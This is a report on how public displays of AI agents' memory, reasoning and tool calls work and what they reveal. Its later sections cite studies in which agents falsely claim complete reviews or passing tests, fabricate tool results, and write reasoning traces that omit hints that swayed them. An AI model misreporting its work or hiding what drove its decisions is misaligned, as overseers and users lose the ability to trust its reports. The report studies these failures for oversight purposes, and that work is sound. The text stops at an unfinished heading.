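# Designing public displays of an AI agent's memory, reasoning and activity

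## What does a public display of an AI agent show?

A public transparency display is an interface that shows an AI agent's memory, reasoning or actions to people outside the operating team, live or as a record. It could be a web page that adds a line each time the agent sends an email, or a video stream with the agent's working notes scrolling beside the picture. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser or a mail account, and reading the results. The display is for outside viewers, who watch the agent but did not set its task and cannot control it.

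Such displays are practical because the language model at the centre of these agents works in text. Its plans, notes and messages are mostly ordinary sentences, which an operator can publish almost unchanged. But the sentences come from different parts of the system, and viewers need to know where each one came from to judge how far to trust it.

### How the agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email, and it keeps nothing from one query to the next. An agent adds software that runs the model repeatedly, carries out its requests and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

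*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, follows. The software first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model receives at that step: standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the environment and the user's request. The model's output usually begins with a reasoning trace (also called chain of thought), the text a model writes before its answer or action. The model then writes either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command and report the output". The software carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again with the longer text. The cycle stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

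The prompt therefore keeps growing, but it must fit within the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one step. Engineers handle this limit in two main ways. The first is compaction, in which the software replaces an overlong prompt with a shorter version and carries on. The second is memory, which is stored text, often written by the agent itself, that the software puts back into the context window in later sessions. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude model playing Pokémon, which kept tallies over thousands of game steps and used its own notes to continue after each reset of the context.

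### One pass through the loop

In this invented case, a community garden uses an agent to handle bookings. On a Tuesday in May, a volunteer named Dilys writes to ask if she can book the polytunnel for a seed-sowing session on Saturday at ten.

The software picks up her email and puts it in a prompt with the garden's standing instructions (one group in the polytunnel at a time, keep replies short), the list of tools, the weekend's calendar entries, and a note the agent saved in March: "Dilys. Hip operation in February. Afternoons are hard for her."

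The model writes a reasoning trace to work out how to answer a request to use the polytunnel. The requested time clashes with a primary school's booking on Saturday from nine until twelve. Saturday afternoon and Sunday at ten are both free, but a note counts against Saturday afternoon, so the model decides to offer Sunday.

After the trace, the model writes two tool calls, one to send Dilys a reply offering Sunday at ten and one to add a line to her note, "Offered Sunday 10:00, waiting to hear." The software sends the email, receives a confirmation from the mail server, saves the new line and appends both results to the prompt. Many agents would also use tool calls to fetch the note and the calendar, so the job would take several passes, but it would leave the same kinds of records.

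| Item left behind | Where it came from | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and tool list | The operator | Memory |
| Dilys's email | Dilys | External interaction |
| Weekend calendar entries | The calendar software | External interaction |
| The note from March | The model, in an earlier session | Memory |
| The reasoning about the clash | The model | Intermediate reasoning |
| The request to send a reply, with the reply's text | The model | External interaction |
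| The mail server's confirmation | The mail server | External interaction |
| The request to extend the note, and its confirmation | The model and the surrounding software | Memory |
| The new line in the note | The model | Memory |
| Time-stamped log entries for both tool calls | The surrounding software | External interaction and memory |
| The network's internal activations during all of this | The network's own computation | Activation reading, if anyone records it |

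### What a display can draw on

Nearly everything in the table is memory, intermediate reasoning or an external interaction, and a display can show any mixture of them. The standing instructions are harder to classify because a person wrote them, rather than the agent. They count as memory here because the software loads the same stored text into every session.

The middle column matters as much as the last. The surrounding software, not the model, writes the log entries, adding one line when a call goes out and another when the result comes back. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a proposal for overseeing agents, describes how such activity logs can help people work out afterwards who or what caused an incident, and points out that the companies running agents can already see the inputs and outputs they would need to record. The model writes the trace and the notes itself, so a trace that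 gives the hip operation as the reason for offering Sunday shows only that the model stated that reason. Whether the operation actually led to the offer is a separate and harder question.

A display can leave gaps even if it publishes everything the operator has. According to Bolin, Codex receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. An operator building on that interface can publish the summary but not the full reasoning.

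Compaction creates a different gap, because the page can show messages that are no longer in the agent's context. A viewer who scrolls back to last week's messages may assume that the agent can still read them, when the software has already replaced them with a summary. Anthropic's coding tool keeps details such as unresolved bugs in the compacted version and drops redundant tool results. Codex's newer method returns a list that includes another encrypted item, so nobody outside OpenAI can read everything the agent is working from.

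Some agents also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own context window. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand. A display that showed only the lead agent would leave out most of the work.

Displays less often include activation readings. As a network processes a prompt and writes its output, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, at every step. Nobody can read these directly, but a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from them. An operator could then show the probe's output on the page as a score or a dial. In the garden case, this might be an estimate of whether the network is treating the sentence it is writing as true. Such a reading is appealing because it does not depend on the model's own description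 of itself. However, the probe must have learned the right property, and somebody must have access to the network's internals. An operator who rents a model by sending and receiving text does not have that access.

### Who is looking

At least four kinds of people might want to see the items in the table. The user, who in the example is the garden's secretary, sets the task. The operator runs and debugs the system. An auditor from outside the operating team checks the system, either to certify it or to find out what went wrong. An outside viewer is anyone else who opens the page.

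The engineering body IEEE has built a standard around differences of this kind. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which IEEE has since ratified, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The draft sets separate scales of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. This report counts the last three groups as auditors. Operators appear in the standard as people who apply it. A system can score well for one group and badly for another, because information counts as transparency only if it is honest, is relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and comes in a form "meaningful to the stakeholder".

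The standard's requirements differ widely between groups. A user of a robot might get a manual, or at a higher level a function that answers "why did you just do that?". An accident investigator gets a time-stamped record of sensor inputs, commands and movements at level 2, the robot's high-level decisions at level 3 and the reasons for them at level 4. For agents made of several cooperating models, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends logging every action, handoff and intermediate output, with an identifier for each agent, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. An activity log provides much of what level 2 requires. A reasoning trace seems an easy way to reach level 4, provided that it gives the real reasons.

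The requirements for the public are much less demanding. The system should identify itself as a machine and, at the next levels, warn people about the data it collects. A public display of an agent's reasoning shows strangers far more than this, and engineers produced much of it for debugging.

The outside viewer sees that material without context. The secretary knows that the school booked months ago and that Dilys will not mind a Sunday, but a stranger sees a clash and an offer and cannot easily tell whether the offer was good. *Visibility into AI Agents* describes real-time monitoring as a way for operators and service providers to step in while a problem is unfolding, but a stranger watching a public page has no control over the agent and can at most write to the operator. The stranger also usually has no stake in the task, and would not be affected if the agent put two groups in the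 polytunnel.

However, viewers have a stake as citizens. Winfield and colleagues argue that the public needs a basic understanding of these systems to debate which are acceptable and how to regulate them. Bystanders may also appear in the agent's data. Dilys did not set the agent's task and does not run it, but its memory includes her operation, and a careless display would publish that detail online.

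Some evidence suggests that current transparency practice is worst at serving the people furthest from a system's controls. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) compared the views of end-users, builders and policymakers on transparency practice for generative AI. Only 28% of end-users said that it reflected their goals very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers, although the three groups wanted broadly similar things. The comparison did not include outside viewers, but they probably fare no better than end-users, who at least chose to use the product.

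### What experimenters measure

Studies of how people react to such systems use a handful of outcome measures, and similar words can stand for quite different things.

Perceived agency is how far a viewer believes that the system has goals and acts on them, and perceived sentience is how far they believe that it has experiences or feelings. Psychologists have long separated the two. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that people usually attribute some mind to AI, but less experience than agency. In one earlier study it reviews, people placed a social robot's agency between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its capacity for experience at about the level of a dead person's.

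The questionnaires are less settled than this suggests. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a survey of the American public, defined sentience for its respondents as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, and its literature review found no established question for measuring whether people perceive it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) measured perceived autonomy and sentience with six items each, on scales from 0 to 100. The autonomy items, the closest match to perceived agency as defined here, asked how far an AI could "decide their own goals", and the sentience items asked about feeling pain and perceiving with senses. Participants who read that a fictional assistant was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it was not, and describing it as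 sentient raised its autonomy rating by about 37 points. These participants read a list of facts about the assistant and never saw a display, but the results suggest that a study measuring only one of the two perceptions could miss an effect on the other.

The labels on a public display may also affect scores on the wider questionnaire that many studies of mind perception use. *Mind Perception in HRI*, a study of reactions to robots, lists the questionnaire's seven agency capacities: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, thought and communication. A page with panels headed "Memory", "Plan" and "Thoughts" names three of them before viewers read the contents. If agency scores then go up, some of the rise may come from viewers repeating the labels.

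Trust is a viewer's attitude that they can depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, such as adopting its answer. Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation*, established this distinction for much of the field. It describes the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust influences whether people rely on a system but does not determine it, since a person may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on.

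Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. A high average trust score is therefore little evidence of calibration, yet *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still measures trust as one overall self-report. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and similarly concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately. Counting how often people agree with the AI does not show this either, unless good and bad advice are counted separately.

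An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose the garden's secretary reviews ten of the agent's booking decisions, seven correct and three mistaken. She rates the chance that each is right, from 0 to 100, and then accepts or overrides it. She sees these ten decisions without any reasoning, and reviews ten comparable ones with a fluent reasoning trace beside each.

| | Bare decisions | With reasoning traces |
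|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all ten | 70 | 89 |
| Average rating, the seven correct | 85 | 92 |
| Average rating, the three mistakes | 35 | 82 |
| Correct decisions accepted | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Mistakes accepted | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Decisions she handled properly | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Her average trust rating, which used to match the agent's true success rate of 70%, is now 19 points too high. The gap between her ratings of correct decisions and of mistakes has shrunk from 50 points to 10, which Lee and See would call a loss of resolution. She now agrees with all ten of the agent's decisions, up from seven. A study that reported only the first row, or only the rate of agreement, could present the traces as a success, even though she accepted all three of the agent's mistakes.

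Unlike the secretary, an outside viewer does not depend on the agent and cannot overrule it. Lee and See hold that trust is at issue only when a person depends on the system for some goal of their own. Viewers of a public display who fill in a trust scale are therefore probably giving something closer to an opinion about whether other people could depend on the agent. That opinion can still be well or badly calibrated, but viewers do not accept or override the agent's decisions, so researchers cannot check the opinion against those choices. A study of outside viewers could fill in only the first three of the table's six rows, and the second and third only if the experimenters had independently established which of the agent's decisions were mistakes.

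## How do existing public displays work?

Experimenters have rarely studied outside viewers, but several working displays already have them. AI Village shows a group of agents pursuing shared goals. Claude Plays Pokémon streams a model playing a video game. Void is an agent with an account on the social network Bluesky. Its operator runs several such agents, including a newer one, Central, which publishes its activity quite differently.

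### AI Village

AI Village is a website where anyone can watch AI agents use computers and talk to each other in a group chat. The charity Sage has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. Sage usually sets a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event or reducing global poverty, and the agents decide how to pursue it. As of June 2026, the site had more than 15 agents, up from four at the start, and they worked from 10 am to 2 pm Pacific time (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*).

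The team adds each new frontier model from a leading company and rarely removes one. It usually splits the chat into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind plus the best open-source model, and the other for the remaining models.

Each agent works in the loop described earlier, with a screen added. Its tools let it type, click at given coordinates or post to the chat, and the server puts a new screenshot in the next prompt. Viewers can follow the screens, the chat and the thoughts the models write as they act. They have less to look at with some agents, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which works only through typed commands because it cannot process images.

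The agents write their own memory. Every 40 actions, the software encourages an agent to use a "consolidate" tool to write a note of everything it should keep. The software adds the note to the end of the memory and starts a new session. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to rewrite it, and the team sets a minimum length for the new version so that the agent does not lose too much at once. The memory carries over from goal to goal, so a line written in the spring can still affect what an agent does in the autumn.

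Agents' memories also lose facts. Binksmith mentions that an agent sometimes stops recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. An agent can search for old events, but another AI reads the transcripts and provides the answer. Someone who has watched for months may therefore know more about an agent's past than its prompt contains.

Fifteen agents working 20 hours a week produce 300 agent hours, more than almost anyone could watch, so most visitors depend on summaries. The timeline that AI Digest, Sage's website, publishes for the Village has a short summary for each goal. In the November 2025 version, a model wrote these, and each carried the label "Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so might contain inaccuracies". One sentence covers the 46 agent hours spent on reducing global poverty. According to it, the agents built a screening tool for poverty benefits, emailed more than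 50 NGOs without getting a reply, and spent their last day "trapped in a Kafkaesque loop" over a formatting error. The label alerts readers to possible factual errors, but the tone also came from the model, and the description of the agents as "trapped" is an interpretation that no person wrote.

From April to August 2025, anyone could post in the agents' group chat. Viewers helped stuck agents, sent agents on random quests and occasionally trolled them. According to the timeline, agents running competing merchandise shops fell for a hoax about surging squirrel stocks. Binksmith writes that outside help was useful while the models were bad at using computers. The team closed the chat to viewers once the models could work alone, because it wanted to be confident that any strategy was the agents' own.

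That change makes the display easier to interpret. While the chat was open, a viewer who saw a clever idea had to check whether a stranger had suggested it. Outsiders can still influence the agents, which browse the web and receive email from people. The team also steers them a little. It sends a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week, all visible in the chat, and it must approve most first contacts with real people.

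Other influences are harder to spot. Gemini agents receive extra instructions, such as never to make more than one tool call in a response. Binksmith publishes these instructions, but someone comparing a Gemini agent with a Claude agent on the live page could easily mistake their effect for a difference between the models. The team gets its models through the companies' interfaces, so it probably cannot show their internal activations. If OpenAI treats the Village as it treats Codex, viewers see only a summary of some agents' reasoning.

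In 2026 the team released more than a year of full transcripts to researchers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It said it could bring only a fraction of the agents' activity to the public's attention and missed a great deal itself. Binksmith suggests researchers could study which agents over-report success the most, and the team published a post on errors, hallucinations and lies on its blog, AI Village, in November 2025. The live page is poorly suited to such questions because a visitor sees one moment at a time. With the transcripts, a researcher can count cases across months and check a timeline summary against the record.

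There is little evidence of how the Village affects its viewers. *My pitch for the AI Village*, a 2025 essay by a donor who helped come up with the project, imagines someone who has been avoiding the subject of AI, and for whom seeing the agents achieve things "makes it finally feel real". The essay cites a team member as saying that this was the main response from people with no affinity for AI. That is a second-hand impression from people who wanted the project to succeed. It also includes people who had only read about the Village, so it cannot show that the visible thoughts had any effect of their own. The donor expected most people to come across the Village through stories and takeaways rather than the site.

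### Claude Plays Pokémon

Anthropic's Claude Plays Pokémon began in February 2025 as a live video stream, and Claude models have made further runs since. The stream shows the model's reasoning beside the game, so viewers can read what the model is about to try and then see what happens. As it plays, the model also edits a knowledge base that serves as its memory. Viewers can chat with each other but do not direct the game.

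This layout makes the text much easier to check than in AI Village. If the reasoning places a door on the left and the picture shows a wall there, anyone can see the mistake. In the Village, an agent may write that a website is broken when it actually clicked in the wrong place, and a viewer would need to know the website to notice. Agents seem to have made this kind of mistake often. In September 2025, according to the timeline's model-written summary, they found that 48% of the bugs they had reported could not be reproduced.

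Viewers of a game stream have more trouble seeing how much the surrounding software helps the model. Binksmith notes that some developers have built game-specific tools that help models playing Pokémon find their way around and understand the state of the game without relying on their poor vision. Models play dramatically better with these tools, but it becomes hard to tell how much of the problem the programmer has solved. The visible reasoning does not show which parts the model solved, because a trace that gives the player's exact position looks the same whether the model worked it out from the picture or the software supplied it.

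The Village team avoids tools made for one task, partly for this reason. To test whether its general-purpose software was limiting the agents, the team also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Over four months, it noticed no major difference between the two copies. This informal comparison covered only one model, but it gives viewers some reason to think that what they see in the Village reflects the models' abilities.

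Reports of how people reacted to the Pokémon stream are anecdotes too. In a partly fictional timeline, *My pitch for the AI Village* describes people finding the Village's first live event "cute, similar to Claude Plays Pokemon", and it credits both projects with insights into the limits of current AI. This is one supporter's impression, and it does not separate the effect of showing the model's reasoning from the appeal of watching it get lost in a children's game.

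### Void

Void is an AI agent that posts and replies on Bluesky. Cameron Pfiffer, who has developed it since June 2025, works at Letta, whose agent software Void runs on. In January 2026, Void had about 1,800 followers and more than 30,000 posts, and its language model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Pfiffer wants networks of AI agents to operate in public. Void's memories, reasoning traces and tool calls are all publicly viewable, according to *ATProtocol is good infrastructure for AI collective intelligence* (Cameron, 2026). Bluesky makes this fairly easy because it runs on AT Protocol, an open system in which each account keeps its data in a repository that other programs can query. The repository can hold ordinary posts as well as records in formats the account's owner has invented.

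Void's public source code shows what goes into these records. Separate functions save the agent's reasoning with a timestamp, the name and full arguments of each tool call, and the agent's memories. The tool-call record has no field for the result, so a reader can see what Void searched for but not what it found. If the server rejects a record, the function writes an error to the operator's log and returns nothing, so Void may have acted even when the public records show a gap.

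Void's public memory records also cover only part of its memory. The repository's README file, *void*, describes three layers. Core memory is always in the prompt and holds the agent's persona, what it knows about users and its picture of the network's current mood. Recall memory is a searchable database of past conversations. Archival memory is long-term storage that the agent searches by meaning. The public records copy only what Void adds to archival memory, and Void has to add one item every time it posts. Many items may exist only because of that rule, so they are weak evidence of what the agent treats as important.

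Core memory, which affects every reply, has become public through a file of the agent's saved state that the repository has included. The version in *Add --config parameter to support multiple agent configurations*, a code change from August 2025, contains a style guide, ideas for posts, notes on people Void had encountered and a running list of faults. The page for that change shows the old text beside the new, so notes that were no longer in Void's memory remained readable. The file offers occasional snapshots, whereas the records appear as the agent works.

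The list of faults shows why viewers need to know who wrote what. Void repeatedly started researching a topic, then searched its archive and found that it had already posted about it. The notes list the cause as a "systemic memory leak" in Letta's software, a diagnosis marked as confirmed. The model wrote that diagnosis itself, and nothing in the notes indicates that an engineer checked it. A viewer could easily mistake it for an engineer's report because it has headings, dates and a severity grade.

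The operator still sees more than the public does. The README describes debug files for conversations on X that include the exact context the software sent to the agent, and a folder of messages that the agent chose not to answer. Neither appears in the three kinds of public record. The context can be important for explaining a reply. The README mentions a fault in which the software, while shortening the conversation history, treated search results from the archive as live instructions. A viewer who saw only the resulting reply could hardly guess that an old memory had caused it.

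Most people who meet Void probably never see the records. Bluesky's public API returns an error for custom records, as *backfilling atproto* explains, so readers have to request them from the agent's own server. *Interacting with Agents*, a guide written for another of Pfiffer's agents, lists the three collections and how to query them. *Reading Minds (Telepathy)* describes a command-line tool that gathers an agent's published thoughts and memories into a dashboard, as a snapshot or in real time. These are tools for programmers, and someone scrolling through Bluesky sees only the posts. Cameron reports that some people have fought with Void without knowing that it was an agent, which is the first thing the public should know according to the IEEE draft.

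People who read the records can discover behaviour that nobody planned. Pfiffer had not told Void to teach newer agents, but he found a line in its reasoning to the effect of "I'm making calculated attempts to train Grunt", another agent on the network. He took this as evidence that Void had decided to teach newer agents, although the trace alone cannot show that the stated aim produced the behaviour.

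Viewers also have far more influence over Void than over the agents in AI Village. The software passes every mention, reply and quotation to Void, except in threads that contain the tag #voidstop, though it can limit how often Void answers particular accounts. Some readers have changed Void's memory. Its style guide from August 2025 includes several corrections to its Dutch and a rule against tagging people repeatedly, which Void added after a user objected. Such rules affect its replies to everyone. People who write to Void in this way have some control over the agent, so they are no longer strictly outside viewers.

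Void's descriptions of itself mix verifiable facts with claims that readers cannot check. *The Architecture of a Social Agent*, a post from Void's account, names the agent's language model and software and describes its layers of memory. It also explains that the agent runs when someone contacts it and at regular intervals, called a "heartbeat". But the post also has headings such as "The Mind" and "The Soul", and it describes Void's consciousness as "not continuous in the human sense".

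The README, which carries the note "void wrote this", calls Void "a continuously evolving digital consciousness". An earlier self-description, *Void* (2025), says the code is public "to provide transparency into my operations". Two sentences later it calls Void's consciousness "an emergent property of the system you see here". A reader who checks the description of the memory system against the code and finds that they match might also believe the claim about consciousness, which reading the code cannot confirm.

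This language also spreads beyond the project. *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (2026), an outside writer's look at agents on the network, introduces Void using its self-description, "a digital entity that observes and analyses the Bluesky network". Pfiffer is more reserved, calling Void clearly not human and writing that he does not value the debates about machine consciousness it has prompted. But visitors to the repository read the agent's account first, and his views are in a separate essay.

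### Central

Pfiffer started Central in January 2026 by giving a new agent a Bluesky account and asking it to connect itself to the network. In *Central*, Cameron (2026) argues for standard record types so that people can watch many agents in the same way. He thinks tool calls are arguably the most important thing to monitor.

Central sorts its notes more finely than Void does, with separate records for concepts, memories of events, passing thoughts, observations of the network, hypotheses and its own development. One hypothesis is that patterns in the stream of public posts can predict collective behaviour. The record gives it 60% confidence, based on a rate of 50 posts a second and some clustering of hashtags. This figure is probably just the model's own estimate, though it looks like a measurement, and the evidence listed does little to support it.

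At that point Central did not publish its tool calls. *Livestreaming to ATProtocol*, a guide from the same project, explains how to publish them. After each tool call, a script posts the tool's name and a short summary. When the agent stops, a second script collects and posts its messages and reasoning. Viewers therefore see the actions before the stated reasons, the reverse of the order in the Pokémon stream.

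The guide's scripts also blank out passwords and access keys, skip routine status checks, and publish only the description that comes with a command, never its raw text. This protects secrets, but it makes the log weaker evidence because the model writes the description as part of the tool call. If an entry read "tidy up old files", viewers could not compare that description with the command itself. Void's records include the full arguments, which makes them riskier to publish but much easier to check.

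### The displays side by side

Models wrote most of the text in all four displays, including some that looks as if it came from a person or from logging software.

| | AI Village | Claude Plays Pokémon | Void | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | Screens, group chat, thoughts | Game and reasoning | Posts, reasoning, tool calls with full arguments, archival memories | Posts, messages, reasoning, summaries of tool calls, sorted notes |
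| Form | Web page with a timeline; transcripts for researchers | Video stream | Social media posts, data records, code repository | Social media posts and data records |
| How live it is | Live for four hours on weekdays | Live during a run | Records appear as it works; core memory only in snapshots | Tool calls appear one by one; reasoning follows when the agent stops |
| Who wrote the text | The agents; staff for goals and steering; another model for timeline summaries | The model | The agent, including descriptions of itself | The agent, including the descriptions of its commands |
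| Can viewers intervene? | Not through the chat since August 2025, but they can email the agents | No | Yes, by mentioning it or replying | Yes, by writing to it on Bluesky |
| What stays hidden | Activations; possibly the full reasoning of some models | Activations; how much the software helps | Activations; results of tool calls; current core memory | Activations; raw commands; passwords and keys; routine checks |

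## Does the display report what really drives the agent?

The reasons shown in these displays are usually the agent's own account of itself. Researchers call such an account faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. An account can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the garden's agent offered Dilys Sunday because of the note about her operation, but its trace mentioned only the school's booking. The trace would be true, but viewers would get the wrong explanation for the offer.

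Establishing what an agent did is much easier than establishing why. The table ranks the usual contents of a display from most to least dependable.

| Item | Who writes it | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log with results | The surrounding software | Which actions the agent took and what came back | Why it took them |
| Memory | Usually the model, in an earlier session | What the model had in front of it | Which note mattered, and whether the note is true |
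| Raw reasoning trace | The model, before acting | Steps that a hard task required | Influences that the model left out |
| The agent's own report | The model, afterwards | What the agent presents as done | What it actually did |
| Summary of a trace | Usually a second model | The general topic of the reasoning | Details, and anything missing from the trace |
| Status label, such as "analysing" | The software or a model | That the system is running | Almost everything else |

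The order is a judgement. An agent's report and a summary of its trace are the hardest to rank against each other, because they go wrong in different ways.

### What the agent did

The activity log comes first because the model cannot omit actions from it or describe them favourably, as it can in its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared logs with final messages in thousands of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. Much of that gap is due to length, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims.

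Claims that no action in the log supports are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such action.

The study also compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. An agent's report matched the log when the agent had followed its plan, but otherwise tended to shift towards what it had planned to do. A public page that shows both the plan and the report could therefore look most consistent in the sessions where the agent did something else. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the report was accurate anyway, because the same model wrote both.

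Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents' reports under controlled conditions. They asked agents running on 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set fit in the model's context window. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

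Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 622 of those (80.4%), the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap, although the prompt had asked it to explain the scope of its review. The results for five of the models, with 100 runs each, follow.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
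|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Another model sorted the responses into these categories and may have misplaced some, but the file counts came directly from the record of tool calls. False claims of a complete review also hid real failures, since the agents that made them missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

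Outside checks may greatly reduce false claims of success. In one of the benchmarks in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents falsely claimed success at a rate of 3% where an independent process could verify their actions, compared with 44–52% where none could.

Logs have limits too, because they can show that an agent sent an email without showing that the email was accurate. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote that it had attached a handbook, although its tool call contained no attachment. In another case, an agent claimed to see a reservation page without taking the snapshot it needed to view the page, and then added two events to a real calendar. A log of that session would correctly record the two new events, but a viewer would have to notice the missing snapshot to doubt their details.

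Viewers also need to see what the tools returned. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that the agents it tested responded to 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on their instructions, by giving a value that the tool had never supplied or making up an excuse for not giving one. They did this mainly when the tool's response did not explicitly report the failure. Void's viewers could not catch such fabrications because they never see the tools' results. A log deserves first place only if it includes those results and, unlike Central's, does not rely on the model to describe its own commands.

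### What the agent remembered

Memory is part of the model's input, so a viewer who can see the current memory knows some of what the model had to work with. The viewer still can't tell which line, if any, affected what the agent did.

*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a correct answer may come from the right memory, an irrelevant one, the model's training or a superficial overlap of words. The paper proposes intervening on the memories to tell these apart. In the garden case, the operator could delete the note about Dilys's operation and run the same request again, preferably many times because a model's output varies. If the agent then started offering Saturday afternoon, the note had probably mattered. Outside viewers cannot run this test, and a page that displays the note beside the reply may lead them to assume that the note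 influenced the reply when nobody has checked.

### What the reasoning trace leaves out

A reasoning trace is better evidence of why an agent acted than an account written afterwards. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything already in the context, including the trace, so changing the trace can change the answer.

But the network also does a great deal of computation that never appears as text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a trace that puts a triangle's hypotenuse at 16 when it should be 13, and later uses 13 to calculate the perimeter. The model corrected the mistake without noting the correction in the trace.

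Researchers usually test for such omissions by planting an influence that they know about:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option. The hint very probably caused the change, because the question is otherwise the same.
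4. They count how many traces from those cases acknowledge the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

**Faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option**

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and the hint changes 50 of its answers to the hinted option. If the traces for 20 of those 50 answers mention the hint, the faithfulness rate is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The rate excludes the other 150 questions because there is no sign that the hint affected them. Dividing by all 200 would give 10%, which combines how often the hint changes an answer with how often the trace then mentions it.

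In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* applied this test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found higher rates. Across 10,276 answers that hints had changed, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. Rates by model ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

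These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of scoring the same traces put the overall rate at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. None of these figures is the chance that a particular trace on a public page is complete.

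The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice. The second result is a problem for displays of agents with memory, because these agents routinely read notes about their earlier decisions, and traces seem most likely to omit this kind of influence.

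Young's results do give operators a reason to publish traces as well as final answers. In a cruder count based on keywords, about 87.5% of traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Someone who saw only the posts or emails of such an agent would miss influences that the model had written in its trace.

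*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful traces on standard test questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful.

### Does an omission make a trace unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts a trace as unfaithful when it may only be incomplete. A network's computation runs in parallel across many parts, and a few sentences cannot describe all of it. A trace that leaves out the hint may still report other steps that contributed to the answer.

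They tested this on three small models from Meta and Google. One method replaced the whole trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. If it did, the answer had depended partly on the text. When the hint came from a professor and the trace never mentioned it, the answer changed in roughly 20–40% of cases for one of the Llama models and generally in less than 20% for the other two models.

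They also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. With the professor hint and groups of 16, this chance approached 90% for Google's Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For two less obvious kinds of hint, generating more traces made little difference. These results support their explanation for some omissions, but others still look like real unfaithfulness.

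The distinction matters to researchers studying what a trace can reveal. It helps outside viewers less, because a display shows them one trace, not 16. If that trace omits what drove the decision, viewers will misunderstand the decision, whatever researchers call the omission.

### When hard tasks make traces more useful

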